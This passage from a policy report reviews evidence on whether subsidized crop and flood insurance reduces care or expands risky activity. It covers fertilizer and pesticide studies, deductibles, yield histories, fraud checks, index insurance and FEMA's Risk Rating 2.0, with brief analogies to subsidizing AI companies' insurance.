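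Bad weather across a region tends to raise crop prices, so a poor harvest does not always mean a poor income. *A Two-Shock Model of the Impact of Crop Insurance on Input Use* (Liu and Black, 2004) added this price effect to Ramaswami's model and found that insurance could then raise or lower the use of either type of input. In one simulation, a farmer who strongly disliked risk used 100 pounds of nitrogen per acre without insurance. With 75% revenue coverage, the farmer used 120 pounds, because the risk-reduction effect added 30 pounds and the moral hazard effect took away 10.

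A rise or fall in fertilizer use therefore doesn't reliably show that farmers took less care. An uninsured farmer may also use more pesticide than would maximize average profit, for fear of losing the crop. If insurance removes that fear, the farmer sprays less, cutting only the spraying that cost more than it earned on average.

### What happened to fertilizer and pesticide use

The early studies disagreed about the direction of the effect. *Insurance, Moral Hazard, and Chemical Use in Agriculture* (Horowitz and Lichtenberg, 1993) compared insured and uninsured corn growers in the Midwest, using a 1987 survey. Insured growers applied 19% more nitrogen per acre and spent 21% more on pesticides. They also treated 63% more acreage with insecticides and 7% more with herbicides. Horowitz and Lichtenberg suggested that pesticides, like fertilizer, might increase risk. This would happen if pests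 did most of their damage in otherwise good years for the crop.

*Crop Insurance, Moral Hazard, and Agricultural Chemical Use* (Smith and Goodwin, 1996) found the opposite among Kansas farmers who grew wheat without irrigation. Insured farmers used fewer chemicals and spent $4.23 less per acre on fertilizer.

Both results could be right, since one study covered wheat in Kansas and the other covered corn in the Midwest. But both studies also had to account for farmers choosing their own insurance. A farmer with a large bank loan and an ambitious plan for growing corn may buy insurance because the bank wants it and fertilizer because corn needs it. A neighbor with no debt and a lot of pasture has less reason to buy either. In a simple comparison, insurance would appear to cause the difference in fertilizer use, even if neither neighbor would have farmed differently without it. Smith and Goodwin,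 who argued that Horowitz and Lichtenberg had overlooked this problem, analyzed the insurance and chemical decisions together.

Later researchers followed the same farms over time, which controls for lasting differences between farms, such as soil quality or the farmer's attitude to risk. In *Does Federal Crop Insurance Make Environmental Externalities from Agriculture Worse?*, Weber, Key and O'Donoghue (2016) made 6,681 before-and-after comparisons using farms that had answered USDA's annual surveys more than once between 2000 and 2013. When a farm's coverage grew by 10%, its spending on fertilizer and other chemicals grew by 0.44%.

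Even that could reflect a farmer's change of plans, such as a switch to corn. So Weber and colleagues used the program's limit on how much coverage a farmer can buy. As subsidies and crop prices rose, farmers who had started with little coverage could expand it much more than those already near the limit. The researchers counted only the growth in coverage predicted by a farm's starting level, and found that 10% more coverage raised chemical spending by just 0.11%. At that rate, doubling coverage would raise chemical spending by less than 1%. The method assumes that the two groups of farmers would otherwise have changed in similar ways, which is plausible but impossible to verify.

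Regmi, Briggeman and Featherstone (2022), in *Effects of crop insurance on farm input use*, reached a similar conclusion with about 30,000 yearly records from Kansas farms between 1993 and 2016. They matched insured farms with uninsured ones of similar size, age, debt and crops. The insured farms spent $2.18 more per acre on fertilizer, $2.22 more on pesticides and herbicides, and $1.47 more on seed, or about $6,100 a year for an average farm. When they compared each farm with itself in other years, the differences shrank to $0.97, $0.65 and $0.35. Much of the apparent effect of insurance came from lasting differences between the farms that bought it and those that did not.

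The remaining differences amount to about 4% of average fertilizer spending and 6% of average spending on pesticides and herbicides, far less than Horowitz and Lichtenberg found. Regmi and colleagues then used a method like that of Weber and colleagues to study changes in the amount of coverage, and found no significant effect on either type of chemical. They did estimate that 10% more coverage cut seed spending by 9.7%. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that insured farms spend more on seed, and the effect is so large that it may be an artifact of the method. The records also do not show which of a farm's crops were insured.

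Insurance can also change chemical use by changing what farmers grow. *Input Use under Cost-of-Production Crop Insurance* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) summarizes a 1999 study by Wu, which found that insured corn growers in central Nebraska used fewer chemicals on a given crop. But insurance also led farmers to convert hay fields and pasture to corn, which needs more chemicals. A study of cornfields alone would therefore have shown chemical use falling, even if it rose across whole farms.

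The effect of insurance also depends on how the policy calculates payments. Corn farmers' insurance in the Philippines pays back a share of what they spent on inputs, so a farmer who plans to use more fertilizer gets a larger payment if the crop fails. A study by He et al. found that insured farmers used more fertilizer and weedkiller than uninsured ones. The study compared different farmers at a single time, so it is open to the same doubts as the early American work.

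### Why the effect on pesticides is so hard to measure

Farmers choose their own insurance, and one way around this problem is to study changes in national subsidy rates, which no individual farmer controls. Biram, Tack and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Challenges for Estimating Moral Hazard Effects of Crop Insurance on Pesticide*, tried this with data on corn, soybeans, wheat and cotton from 45 states between 1965 and 2019. They expected insurance to grow most in states whose farmers had already favored the coverage levels that received the biggest subsidy increases. They also adjusted for pesticides becoming more potent per pound over the years.

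The subsidy rates changed everywhere at once, which made their effect hard to isolate. Controlling for everything else that affected the whole country in a given year leaves hardly any variation in subsidies to study. Controlling only for smooth trends over time leaves enough variation, but the estimate may then include the effects of other changes around the same time.

For corn, the two approaches produced opposite results. Taken literally, the first implied that insuring all of a state's corn would multiply pesticide spending by about seven, and the second implied that it would cut spending by 85%. Neither estimate is believable. Adding weather and genetically modified seed to the analysis made the estimates for corn fairly consistently negative under one measure of insurance, and those for cotton mostly positive. The results for soybeans and wheat remained inconclusive. Biram and colleagues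 concluded that policymakers should be cautious about relying on any of this research.

State averages are too crude to detect a modest change in farmers' behavior, so the failure to find a stable effect on pesticide use does not show that there is none. The farm-level studies are better evidence, and they suggest that any effect on chemical use over a whole year is small.

### Care in bad seasons

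One reason for the small effect may be that farmers expect to need insurance again. A farmer who lets a crop fail will have a poorer harvest record, which reduces later payments. *Ag Economists Study How Crop Insurance May Affect Input Decisions* (Walters, 2018) describes University of Nebraska research that added this to a model of farmers' decisions. When it was included, the incentive to cut back on inputs almost disappeared. This result assumes that farmers plan for future seasons, and it comes from the model rather than from observing what farmers did.

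An average over many years can also hide carelessness in the years when it matters most. By the middle of a drought, an insured farmer may know that a claim is coming, so money spent on saving part of the crop would mostly reduce the insurance payment.

Yu and Hendricks (2020), in *Input Use Decisions with Greater Information on Crop Conditions*, quote a farmer in southwest Ohio, which had poor weather in 2016. He or she guessed that growers there had sprayed less than 20% of the usual fungicide on their corn, because those expecting an insurance payment saw the fungicide as "a non-recoverable cost". Yu and Hendricks also cite a 1997 study by Coble and colleagues, which found a significant gap between the yields of insured and uninsured farms in poor years. Both the guess and the yield gap are consistent with insured farmers giving up on crops that uninsured farmers would try to save. But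 one farmer's guess is weak evidence on its own, and the insured farms may have had riskier land.

Yu and Hendricks modeled how this behavior would change as forecasts improved. Insured farmers would spend less when the forecast was bad and more when it was good. Over many years, their average spending would move closer to that of uninsured farmers, so moral hazard would seem to shrink. But insurance payments would probably rise, because insured farmers would cut spending in the years with the most claims. By the same reasoning, the small average effects in the Kansas and national studies do not rule out a larger effect on losses.

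On the other hand, insurance may help some farmers grow more. Weber and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Cornaggia, which found that county yields rose after insurance became available for more crops. Banks may charge insured farmers less interest, and those farmers can then afford better equipment. If insurance had mainly made farmers careless, yields should have fallen.

### Acreage and the choice of crop

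The evidence on planting is more consistent. Yu, Smith and Sumner (2016), in *The Effects of the Premium Subsidies in the U.S. Federal Crop Insurance*, describe two ways in which a premium subsidy can increase the acreage of an insured crop. The profit effect is that the subsidy makes the crop more profitable on average, even if the farmer's coverage stays the same. The coverage effect is that cheaper insurance leads farmers to buy more of it, which makes the crop less risky to grow.

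Their study, a working draft, used about 180,000 yearly county records from across the country, covering seven major crops from 1989 to 2014. Over that period, the average subsidy rose from about 2 to about 9 cents per dollar of insured value. Simply comparing subsidies with plantings would understate the effect, because the riskiest crops receive the largest subsidies and farmers plant less of them for other reasons. Yu and colleagues therefore looked at the part of the increase that came from Congress raising national subsidy rates.

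They estimated that a 10% increase in the subsidy raised a crop's acreage by 0.39%, three times the estimate without this correction. They also compared acreage before and after each law separately. A 10% increase in the subsidy was associated with about 0.3% more acreage around the 2000 law and 0.2% more around the 2008 law. The estimate for the 1994 law was smaller and not statistically significant.

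These numbers look small because the subsidy is small compared with the value of a crop. Yu and colleagues calculate that a subsidy worth 1% of a crop's revenue increased its acreage by about 1.1%, a larger response than most studies find for an equal rise in the crop's price. They attribute the difference to the coverage effect.

The July 2025 law raised the subsidy at 75% coverage from 55% of the premium to 60%, an increase of about 9%. If the estimate still holds, this would add about a third of 1% to the acreage of an insured crop in the first year. The effect would grow over time because farmers tend to repeat much of last year's planting. In Yu and colleagues' equation, the eventual response to a lasting change is more than three times the initial one.

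Most of the earlier studies that Yu and colleagues review also found modest effects. In a 2001 simulation, removing all crop insurance subsidies reduced the total acreage of eight major crops by about 0.4%. In another, from 2004, cutting premiums for corn and soybeans by 30% increased corn acreage by 0.28% to 0.49%. Wu's Nebraska study is an exception. It estimated that making insurance available for corn raised corn's share of the land by between 5% and 27%, but making insurance available is a much larger change than altering the price of existing insurance.

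More acreage of one crop may come from plowing up pasture or from planting less of another crop. Yu and colleagues accounted for the subsidy on each crop's main competitor and found that raising it reduced the crop's acreage only slightly. If the subsidy rose by 10% for both crops, the first crop's acreage would still grow by about 0.34%. Some of that land could come from other crops, so the total farmed area would probably grow by less.

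Weber and colleagues found little sign of expansion within individual farms. More coverage slightly reduced the share of its land that a farm harvested and had almost no effect on how much the farm specialized in one crop. This does not necessarily contradict the acreage study by Yu and colleagues, because a farmer can grow more corn by renting another field, which would not raise the share of the farm under crops. The studies also examined different things. Weber and colleagues studied the amount of insurance, whereas Yu and colleagues studied the subsidy, which makes a crop more profitable even if the farmer's coverage does not change.

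More planting does not always mean much more risk. A 2003 study by Goodwin and Smith found that crop insurance had little effect on soil erosion. If subsidies had led farmers to plow a great deal of fragile land, erosion should have increased.

### Adapting to extreme heat

Besides using fertilizer and pesticide, farmers can protect their crops by choosing heat-tolerant seeds, changing the planting date, installing irrigation or dropping a crop that no longer suits the climate. These measures cost money every year and pay off mainly in hot years, when insurance would cover part of the loss. Insurance might therefore discourage them more than it discourages fertilizer, which also increases the harvest in good years.

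According to Regmi and colleagues, Annan and Schlenker suggested in a 2015 paper on crop insurance and extreme heat that subsidized insurance may weaken farmers' incentive to adapt to extreme weather. One way to test this is to see whether heat damages insured crops more than uninsured ones.

Such a test captures every kind of precaution, including those that no survey records, but it is harder to interpret. Insured crops might suffer more because their owners took fewer precautions (reduced care), because farmers in places prone to heat bought more insurance (adverse selection), or because the subsidy had brought crops to hotter and drier land (expanded activity).

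### Less care or more activity?

The evidence that subsidized insurance led farmers to plant more is stronger than the evidence that it made them take less care. Several studies with different methods found that cheaper insurance increased the acreage of insured crops, and the best of them used changes in national policy that individual farmers could not control. Studies of fertilizer and pesticide use disagree about whether insurance raises or lowers it, and those with better methods tend to find smaller effects. The most plausible signs of reduced care are in how farmers treat failing crops and adapt to heat, but the evidence there is more limited.

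This is only partly reassuring about AI. Fertilizer earns a farmer money in most years, so insured farmers still have a reason to buy it. Some safety work at an AI company is similar, such as testing that makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. Other work, such as preparing for a rare catastrophe, may bring the company little benefit except a lower chance of loss. That work is more like protection against extreme heat than like fertilizer.

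It also matters whether the insurance or the subsidy caused these changes. Ramaswami's two effects would occur even if farmers paid the full premium. Most of the research on fertilizer and pesticide compares farmers with more and less insurance, so it offers little evidence about who should pay for it. Weber et al. and Regmi et al. measured coverage by the premium a farm paid per acre. A larger subsidy lowers that premium for the same policy, so the measure cannot isolate the subsidy's effect on care.

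The subsidy contributed to any change in care at least indirectly, by persuading farmers to buy more coverage. Regmi and colleagues infer from their Kansas results that using larger subsidies to encourage higher coverage may not increase moral hazard in chemical use. The subsidy's direct influence is clearest in the acreage results, because the profit effect would occur even if no farmer changed their coverage. A government could produce the same effect by paying farmers to grow those crops without insuring them.

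## Subsidized crop insurance: deductibles, yield histories and loss inspection

American farmers may have stayed fairly careful because their insurance leaves them with part of the risk. A farmer bears the first part of every loss, a poor harvest reduces later coverage, and the insurer can refuse to pay for losses caused by neglect. All of these safeguards have gaps, some of which Congress created.

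### Deductibles and coverage levels

A farmer chooses a coverage level between 50% and 85% of the farm's expected harvest or revenue, and the rest is the deductible. Suppose a 100-acre cornfield normally yields 100 bushels an acre and corn sells for $4 a bushel, so a normal crop is worth $40,000. If a dry summer cuts the harvest to 65 bushels an acre, the farmer loses $14,000. A policy with 75% coverage guarantees 75 bushels an acre and pays for the missing 10, or $4,000 for the whole field.

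| Coverage level | Deductible | Payment for a 65-bushel harvest | Loss left with the farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20,000 | $0 | $14,000 |
| 65% | $14,000 | $0 | $14,000 |
| 75% | $10,000 | $4,000 | $10,000 |
| 85% | $6,000 | $8,000 | $6,000 |

The deductible gives the farmer a strong reason to avoid small losses but no reason to limit a loss that already exceeds it. If the farmer with 75% coverage could still save another 5 bushels an acre in August, the extra corn would sell for $2,000, but the insurance payment would fall by the same amount. So a deductible does little to stop farmers from giving up on a failing crop, one of the more plausible kinds of carelessness in the research on farm inputs.

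Subsidies have also made deductibles smaller. The 80% and 85% coverage levels became available in 1999. Mavroutsikos, Giannakas and Walters (2021) report in *The Role of Premium Subsidies in Crop Insurance* that the average subsidy in 2000 was $2.49 an acre at these two levels and $4.74 at lower ones. A law passed that year made the subsidy larger at the two higher levels, and in 2001 the averages were $9.23 there and $8.29 at lower levels. The share of insured acres with 80% or 85% coverage rose from 5.9% to 9.3% in one year, and to 26% by about 2019. Some of that growth would probably have happened anyway because the levels were new, but Babcock and Hart's estimates for lower coverage levels also suggest that farmers choose smaller deductibles when the government pays part of the cost.

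The subsidy rate falls as coverage rises, which limits this effect. Suppose the full premium is $20 an acre at 75% coverage and $35 at 85%. At current rates the government pays $12 of the $20 premium and about $14 of the $35 premium, so a farmer who moves up to 85% pays nearly $13 of the extra $15. If the government paid 60% at both levels, the farmer would pay only $6 of it. The declining rates fit the law's stated purpose, which farmdoc daily (2025) quotes as "encouraging the broadest possible participation of producers". High subsidy rates at lower coverage levels bring farmers into the program, while farmers who want a very small deductible pay a larger share of the premium themselves.

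The government pays the whole premium for the most basic policy, which covers only losses beyond half the crop and pays for them at 55% of the expected price. The farmer pays only a fee of $655 per crop in each county (Rosch 2021, *Federal Crop Insurance*). Being careful can't save a farmer with this policy any premium, but the deductible is so large that the farmer still has plenty of reason to protect the crop.

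Du, Feng and Hennessy argue in *Rationality of Choices in Subsidized Crop Insurance Markets* that if premiums match expected losses and the dollar subsidy rises with coverage, a rational, risk-averse farmer will choose the highest coverage level. Many farmers choose less. The more a policy costs them out of pocket, the less likely they are to pick it, even when it would bring them a larger subsidy. Insurers bill farmers only for the unsubsidized part of the premium, so some may not know how large the subsidy is. Rosch asks whether farmers would choose lower coverage if they had to pay the full premium first and claim the subsidy back. If so, a government could keep deductibles larger without cutting the subsidy.

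A proportional subsidy also discourages farmers from insuring their fields together. When one policy covers several fields, a good harvest on one offsets a bad harvest on another, so the premium is lower and the subsidy is worth fewer dollars. Du and colleagues explain that the government therefore has to subsidize a higher share of the premium to persuade farmers to combine fields, which is why combined fields, called enterprise units, get a subsidy of up to 80%.

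Combining can also discourage farmers from diversifying, because growing crops that fail in different years makes a combined claim less likely and so reduces their insurance payments. Klosin and Solomon (2024) found that broader policies reduced crop diversity, and that diversity rose again after reforms narrowed them. The loss of diversity cost the government $3 to $4 for roughly every $1 of extra value that farmers got from the broader insurance.

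Farmers can also insure much of the deductible with the heavily subsidized county-level add-on, the Supplemental Coverage Option. It covers losses between the farm policy's coverage level and 86% of the expected crop, a limit that rises to 90% in 2027. At the higher limit, it could repay up to $6,000 of the cornfield's $10,000 deductible. The July 2025 law lets farmers buy the add-on for land also enrolled in a free federal program that pays when county crop revenue falls. The Congressional Research Service notes that the two may compensate for some of the same losses.

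The county-based add-on weakens the deductible's incentive to prevent losses less than it appears to. One farm has almost no influence on the county's average, so the add-on pays nearly the same whether or not the farmer saves part of the crop. Raising the farm's own coverage from 75% to 85% would weaken that incentive more.

### Pricing from a farm's own harvests

The expected harvest in a farm's policy is an average of its own records for the past four to ten years, known as its actual production history. Suppose the cornfield has ten records of 100 bushels an acre and then has a year of 40. The new record replaces one of the old ones, and the average falls to 94. With 75% coverage, the guarantee falls from 75 bushels to 70.5, and it stays lower until the bad year drops out of the record. For a newer farm with only four records of 100, the same bad year would lower the average to 88 and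 the guarantee to 66 bushels.

Farmers can't avoid the effect of a poor yield history by withholding records, because the USDA assigns a farm with no records an expected harvest of only 65% of the county average.

A bad year can also raise the price of each dollar of cover, because the USDA adjusts premium rates for the farm's record. Suppose the rate rises from 8% to 9% of the amount insured. The full premium then goes from $24 an acre to $25.38, although the policy now covers $282 of corn instead of $300. If the farm has a one-in-five chance of a claim each year, the lower guarantee also reduces its insurance payments by an average of $3.60 an acre a year.

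| Yearly cost of the bad year, per acre | No subsidy | 60% subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher premium | $1.38 | $0.55 |
| Smaller insurance payments | $3.60 | $3.60 |
| Total | $4.98 | $4.15 |

The subsidy removes 60% of the premium increase but only about a sixth of the total penalty, because the government doesn't replace the lost cover. A proportional subsidy therefore weakens a penalty much less when the penalty reduces the policy's payout than when it raises the premium.

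Even so, the penalty is small compared with the amounts at stake in a failing season. Suppose the farmer could have saved 10 of the 60 lost bushels. That would have saved $40 of corn an acre but reduced the insurance payment by the same $40. The farmer would gain only about $7 over the next ten years, from the better yield record, and so would have no financial reason to spend more than $7 to save the corn. The $7 figure rests on invented premium rates and an invented chance of a claim, but averaging yields over ten years will usually make the reward small.

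*Input Use under Crop Insurance* (Mieno, Walters and Fulginiti, 2018) seems to contradict this. In its Nebraska model, yield histories almost eliminated the incentive to cut back on inputs. Both conclusions can be right. Farmers buy many inputs in spring, before they know whether they will have a claim, and in most years they keep the whole benefit. A small extra reward may be enough to justify that spending, but not to justify rescuing a crop in the middle of a drought.

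Car insurance provides some evidence from real behavior. *Estimating the Effect of Crop Insurance on Input Use* (He, Rejesus and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2005 study by Dionne and colleagues, which found that accidents fell after new rules raised premiums for drivers with worse records.

He and colleagues also describe a subsidy that preserves price differences between risk classes. For corn farmers in the Philippines, the government pays a premium share equal to 10.62% of the amount insured, whatever the risk. A low-risk farmer without a bank loan pays another 5.83% and a high-risk one pays 11.48%, so the high-risk farmer bears the entire difference of 5.65 percentage points. If the government instead paid about 65% of both premiums, the difference would shrink to 2 points. The risk classes depend on past damage across a province, not on how well each farmer works, so the higher price may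 discourage planting in dangerous places but can't reward an individual farmer's care.

Congress and the USDA have weakened the American yield-history rule by letting farmers in some counties pay to leave disastrous years out of their averages. In an example from Rosch, this raises a farm's average from 100 bushels an acre to 110. With 75% coverage and a harvest of 65 bushels an acre, the payment rises from 10 bushels an acre to 17.5.

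Farmers can use this option only for years when the county's yield was less than half its ten-year average, so they can't drop a year when only their own crop failed. The USDA still counts the dropped years when it assesses how risky the land is. But an insured farmer is most tempted to abandon a crop during a severe regional drought, and the option removes most of the later penalty for doing so.

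### Loss adjustment and good farming practice

When a farmer reports a loss, the insurer sends a loss adjuster to verify it. The policy covers only losses from unavoidable natural causes, and the farmer must have followed the USDA's guidance on good farming practice. If a claim looks suspicious, the USDA may direct the insurer to gather measurements of the crop, photographs, and receipts for seed and fertilizer, which can help show whether neglect contributed to the loss.

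Inspectors often judge a field by comparing it with others nearby. This can reveal one careless farmer, but not a district where all the farmers have become careless. If the Ohio farmer's guess about fungicide was right, an unsprayed field there would have looked normal.

Most policies also pay when bad weather prevents a farmer from planting on time, so there may be no crop to inspect. *Moral Hazard and Subsidized Crops* (2019) gives the example of a corn grower with 75% coverage who cannot plant 20 acres and receives $2,700, or $135 an acre. The adjuster may be able to confirm that the spring was wet, but will find it much harder to tell whether a more determined farmer could have planted.

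### Data mining and spot checks

The 2000 law that raised premium subsidies also required the USDA to search its insurance records for signs of abuse. Each year a contractor lists farmers whose claims are unusually large or frequent for their area. These farmers receive a letter warning that an inspector will visit at least one of their fields in the coming season. The 2016 list covered about 0.3% of all policies and 3% of the money paid in claims, according to the USDA Office of Inspector General's *RMA's Utilization of Contracted Data Mining Results*.

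*Crop Insurance* (2012), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), cites USDA officials as saying that about two-thirds of the farmers who receive a letter reduce or stop their claims for at least two or three years. The USDA estimates that the checks saved $838 million between 2001 and 2010, and $1.16 billion by 2015.

The early estimates are probably too high. In 2002, for example, claims by listed farmers fell from about $234 million to $122 million, and the USDA counted the whole drop as savings. But farmers may be listed partly because of bad luck, and many would have had a better year even without a letter. In 2011 the USDA began adjusting for the losses of other farmers in the same area. The average yearly estimate was $84 million before this change and $64 million in the five years after it. The USDA Office of Inspector General warned that even the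 newer figures might be too high or too low, since they leave out any savings after the first year.

Park, Zheng and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence in *Somebody's watching me!*. They followed counties over time and found that those with more farmers on the list had lower insurance payments after the letters went out. The effect lasted a couple of years beyond the first. It is less clear what the farmers did differently. Some may have farmed more carefully, others may have stopped making false claims, and a few may have been afraid to file honest ones.

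The USDA often did not follow through on the threat of inspection. GAO found that the agency had no inspection results for 20% of the listed farmers' fields in 2009 and 28% in 2010. North Dakota completed nearly all of its inspections, but Colorado had no record of completing any of the 101 requested over the two years. Local offices blamed a shortage of staff, and some saw little point in inspecting because they never heard what happened afterwards. The USDA also rarely told insurers when an inspector had found a healthy crop. In one case, the agency did not notice that two farmers with crops in good condition had filed claims for nearly $300,000 shortly after the inspection.

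Since 2012, insurers have inspected half of the listed policies and USDA staff have inspected the other half. In each of 2015 and 2016, USDA staff found more than 100 cases, over 5% of their share, in which a crop's condition differed from that of neighboring crops. Insurers reported no fraud, waste or abuse in their half. They told the auditors that their visits deterred it, but USDA visits should have had the same effect. The two results are not strictly comparable, because an unusual crop does not prove fraud. Still, insurers may have less reason to search carefully for fraud when the government shares their losses.

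Adjusters and insurance agents can also take part in fraud. In the largest crop insurance fraud that GAO describes, tobacco farmers worked with both. The 2000 law required the USDA to review agents and adjusters with unusually high losses, but in 2017 the department's auditors found that some insurers did nothing with the names they received.

The program's official error rate is low. The federal page *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation (FCIC)* puts accurate payments at 96.7% in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 98.6% in 2021. The remaining 3.3% came to about $760 million. The USDA bases the error rate on a random sample of policies and counts underpayments and clerical mistakes as well as overpayments. The rate is therefore not a measure of fraud, and it is even less useful for measuring moral hazard, because a payment for a neglected crop can count as correct if the paperwork is accurate.

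The Philippines monitors its insured farmers more closely. Technicians supervise all of them during the growing season and check that they use the seed and fertilizer listed in their farm plans. He et al. attribute insured corn farmers' heavier use of fertilizer and weedkiller to this supervision. But they had no data on how often technicians visited, and the policy's repayment of input costs could explain the result on its own.

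### Insurance that pays on rainfall or county harvests

Index insurance removes most of the need for inspection because it pays according to a measurement the policyholder can't influence, such as rainfall at a weather station or the average harvest in a county.

Suppose a rainfall index policy pays $60 an acre in a drought. A farmer who saves 10 bushels still gets the $60 and can sell the corn for $40. Under an ordinary policy, if the harvest was already below the guarantee, saving the corn would reduce the payment by $40. The index policy lets the farmer keep the full $40, even if the government pays most of the premium. Index insurance can still encourage farmers to plant more land or riskier crops, as ordinary crop insurance does.

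*Agricultural Decisions after Relaxing Credit and Risk Constraints* (Dean Karlan and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment with rainfall insurance for farmers in northern Ghana. The researchers randomly assigned farmers to receive insurance, cash, both or neither, which avoids the problem in the American studies that farmers choose their own insurance. Insured farmers spent more on their farms and made riskier production choices, as Ramaswami's theory predicts when insurance reduces a farmer's risk without reducing the reward for a larger harvest. The extra risk was not necessarily harmful, because fear of drought had been keeping farmers from investments that were profitable on average.

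Index insurance does not eliminate cheating. American ranchers and farmers can collect on rainfall insurance for pasture without proving that the grass failed. But the payment depends on how much land they insure, and some reported more acres than qualified. The USDA's 2023 review found that overreported acreage caused most of the errors that insurers could not have detected from the records available to them.

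The main drawback is basis risk, meaning that the payment may not match the loss. A storm can bring rain to the weather station but miss the farm, or pests can destroy a crop in a year of good rain. The farmer then loses the crop, receives no payment, and is worse off than without the policy because of the premium. In Ghana, farmers were more likely to buy insurance again after they or people they knew had received a payment, and Karlan and colleagues attributed some of the reluctance to buy it to basis risk and distrust. A subsidy can persuade more farmers to buy insurance despite basis risk, but it doesn't make payments match losses more closely.

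## Subsidized flood insurance and the move to risk-based prices

For about fifty years, the US National Flood Insurance Program charged many homeowners less than their expected losses. In October 2021, it began to base each premium on the individual property's risk. Most research on crop insurance covers periods when subsidies grew, but this change lets researchers study what people did when a subsidy began to shrink. People built less on land where insurance had become more expensive, but it is less clear that they took better care of existing houses there.

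### How the program kept premiums low

Private insurers largely stopped covering floods after the Mississippi flood of 1927. Congress created the federal flood insurance program in 1968 to replace some of the government's spending on disaster aid. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the program and sets the prices. Private companies sell most of the policies and handle the claims in return for about 30% of the premium, but the government bears the losses, so the companies lose nothing by insuring a house that is likely to flood.

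Homeowners can buy a policy only if their community has adopted rules for building in flood zones. Those with a federally backed mortgage must buy flood insurance if FEMA's maps show at least a 1% chance of a flood at their property each year.

Congress deliberately kept some premiums low. Fabian explains in *The Price of Risk* (2024) that houses built before FEMA had mapped the local flood risk received a discount. Congress expected floods to destroy these houses eventually, so it saw the discount as temporary. In October 2023, about 15% of policies still had it. Many owners also kept their old price after a new map moved their house into a riskier zone.

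Even the supposedly full prices reflected risk only crudely. Insuring the same kind of house for $200,000 cost as much in Rhode Island as in Florida, where the risk is much higher. Within a flood zone, insuring a house 10 feet from the shore could cost the same as insuring one 100 feet away. FEMA accounted for river and coastal floods in its prices but not heavy rain, and many of its maps were out of date.

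The old prices also ignored the value of the house, as GAO's *Flood Insurance* (2023) points out. Cover of $250,000 cost the same for a $5 million house as for a $250,000 one, even though a shallow flood can easily cause $250,000 of damage to the first and only a rare and severe flood would do that much damage to the second.

The law also limits how quickly FEMA can raise prices that are too low. Premiums for most main homes can rise by at most 18% a year, and those for many second homes and businesses by at most 25%. Some owners beside inland rivers, however, paid too much because FEMA priced their zone like a more dangerous one near the coast.

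GAO blames the discounts for most of the program's debt. Between 2005 and 2023, FEMA borrowed $36.5 billion from the US Treasury to pay claims, mostly after hurricanes Katrina, Sandy and Harvey. Congress canceled $16 billion of the debt in 2017. By early 2025, the program owed about $22.5 billion and was accumulating $1.7 million in interest a day (García 2026, *Federal flood insurance carries 2 moral hazards*).

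The program had 4.5 million policies in 2026, down from 5.5 million in 2010, according to GAO's October 2026 report *Flood Insurance*. Congress has passed more than 35 short extensions of the program since its last long-term authorization ended in 2017, according to Simpson's *National Flood Insurance Program Could Lapse (Again) This Week* (2026). The program lapsed for six weeks in the autumn of 2025 and for two days in February 2026. During a lapse, FEMA cannot sell new policies, but existing ones stay in force. The current extension ends on December 11, 2026.

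### Risk Rating 2.0

FEMA's new pricing method, Risk Rating 2.0, takes account of a property's distance from water, its elevation, its foundation and the cost of rebuilding it. FEMA uses several computer models to estimate likely losses, including those from floods caused by heavy rain. The new prices applied to new policies from October 2021 and to renewals from April 2022.

In December 2022, the median premium was $689 a year, and GAO calculated that it would have to rise to $1,288 to cover the full risk. About a third of policyholders were already paying full-risk premiums, many of them after their premiums were cut. Another 9% would eventually need increases of more than 300%.

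New customers pay the full price immediately, while existing customers' premiums rise to it gradually. In a GAO example, a homeowner who had been paying $1,017 has a full price of $2,200, but the 18% limit means the premium rises only to $1,200 in the first year.

This limit can delay the reward for protecting a house. Suppose work on the house lowers the full price from $2,200 to $1,700 and nothing else changes. The premium is still $1,200 in the first year, $1,416 in the second and $1,671 in the third, the same as without the work. The homeowner saves $272 in the fourth year and $500 a year after that. If the government instead paid a fixed share of the full price, with the same first bill of $1,200, the work would save the homeowner about $270 a year from the start. For the first few years, phasing out a subsidy this way can therefore weaken the incentive to protect the house more than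 a proportional subsidy would.

GAO expected 95% of policies to reach the full price by 2037, and the total shortfall in premiums to be about $27 billion. Limiting yearly premium increases to 9% would raise the shortfall to $69 billion.

Risk Rating 2.0 is useful to researchers because it changed little besides prices. The rules about who could buy insurance, who had to buy it and how to build in flood zones stayed the same. Some earlier studies compared communities before and after they joined the program, but joining both changed the building rules and made insurance available. Researchers can now compare places where premiums rose sharply with places where they hardly changed. New houses provide the clearest test, because their owners pay the full price immediately.

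### New building in Florida and North Carolina

Jacob Fabian, an economist at Brown University, used tax records covering land throughout Florida and in 47 of North Carolina's 100 counties. For each plot, he calculated the cost of insuring a one-story house under the old and new prices. He averaged the results over small neighborhoods, separating land inside the flood zone from land outside it. He also measured the share of vacant plots that developers built on each year from 2016 to 2023.

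In neighborhoods where premiums rose substantially, the share of plots developed fell by 36% in North Carolina and 14% in Florida, compared with neighborhoods where premiums changed little. On average, a 10% increase in the premium reduced building by 2% to 3% in North Carolina and by about 1% in Florida.

Fabian concludes that the old prices caused moral hazard, especially in Florida. Building there fell as soon as the prices changed, mainly in flood zones and in places with many second homes. Floridians have plenty of experience with floods, so Fabian infers that buyers knew about the danger and accepted it because insurance was cheap.

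In North Carolina, construction fell more gradually, and the decline came from land outside the flood zones, concentrated in neighborhoods with little experience of hurricanes and few flood policies. Buyers there may have learned from the new prices that the land was more dangerous than they had thought. If so, most of the decline in North Carolina is not evidence of moral hazard, because buyers who didn't know about a risk were not counting on someone else to pay for it.

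In both states, the change was in the activity level, like the extra planting that followed larger crop subsidies. An AI insurance subsidy would also affect products that companies have not yet launched, so new construction is probably a better comparison than the upkeep of existing houses.

The true effect may be smaller than these estimates. If developers moved projects from neighborhoods where premiums rose to neighborhoods where they did not, the comparison would count each move twice, as a loss in one place and a gain in the other. In Florida neighborhoods where premiums rose, developers also built more homes and more living space per developed plot, so the number of homes at risk may have fallen by less than 14%.

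The North Carolina result is also less robust. Fabian estimated that the reform reduced building there by 27% when he included neighborhoods where premiums fell. When he allowed for the possibility that building trends already differed between neighborhoods, that estimate shrank to about 6%, while the Florida estimate held up.

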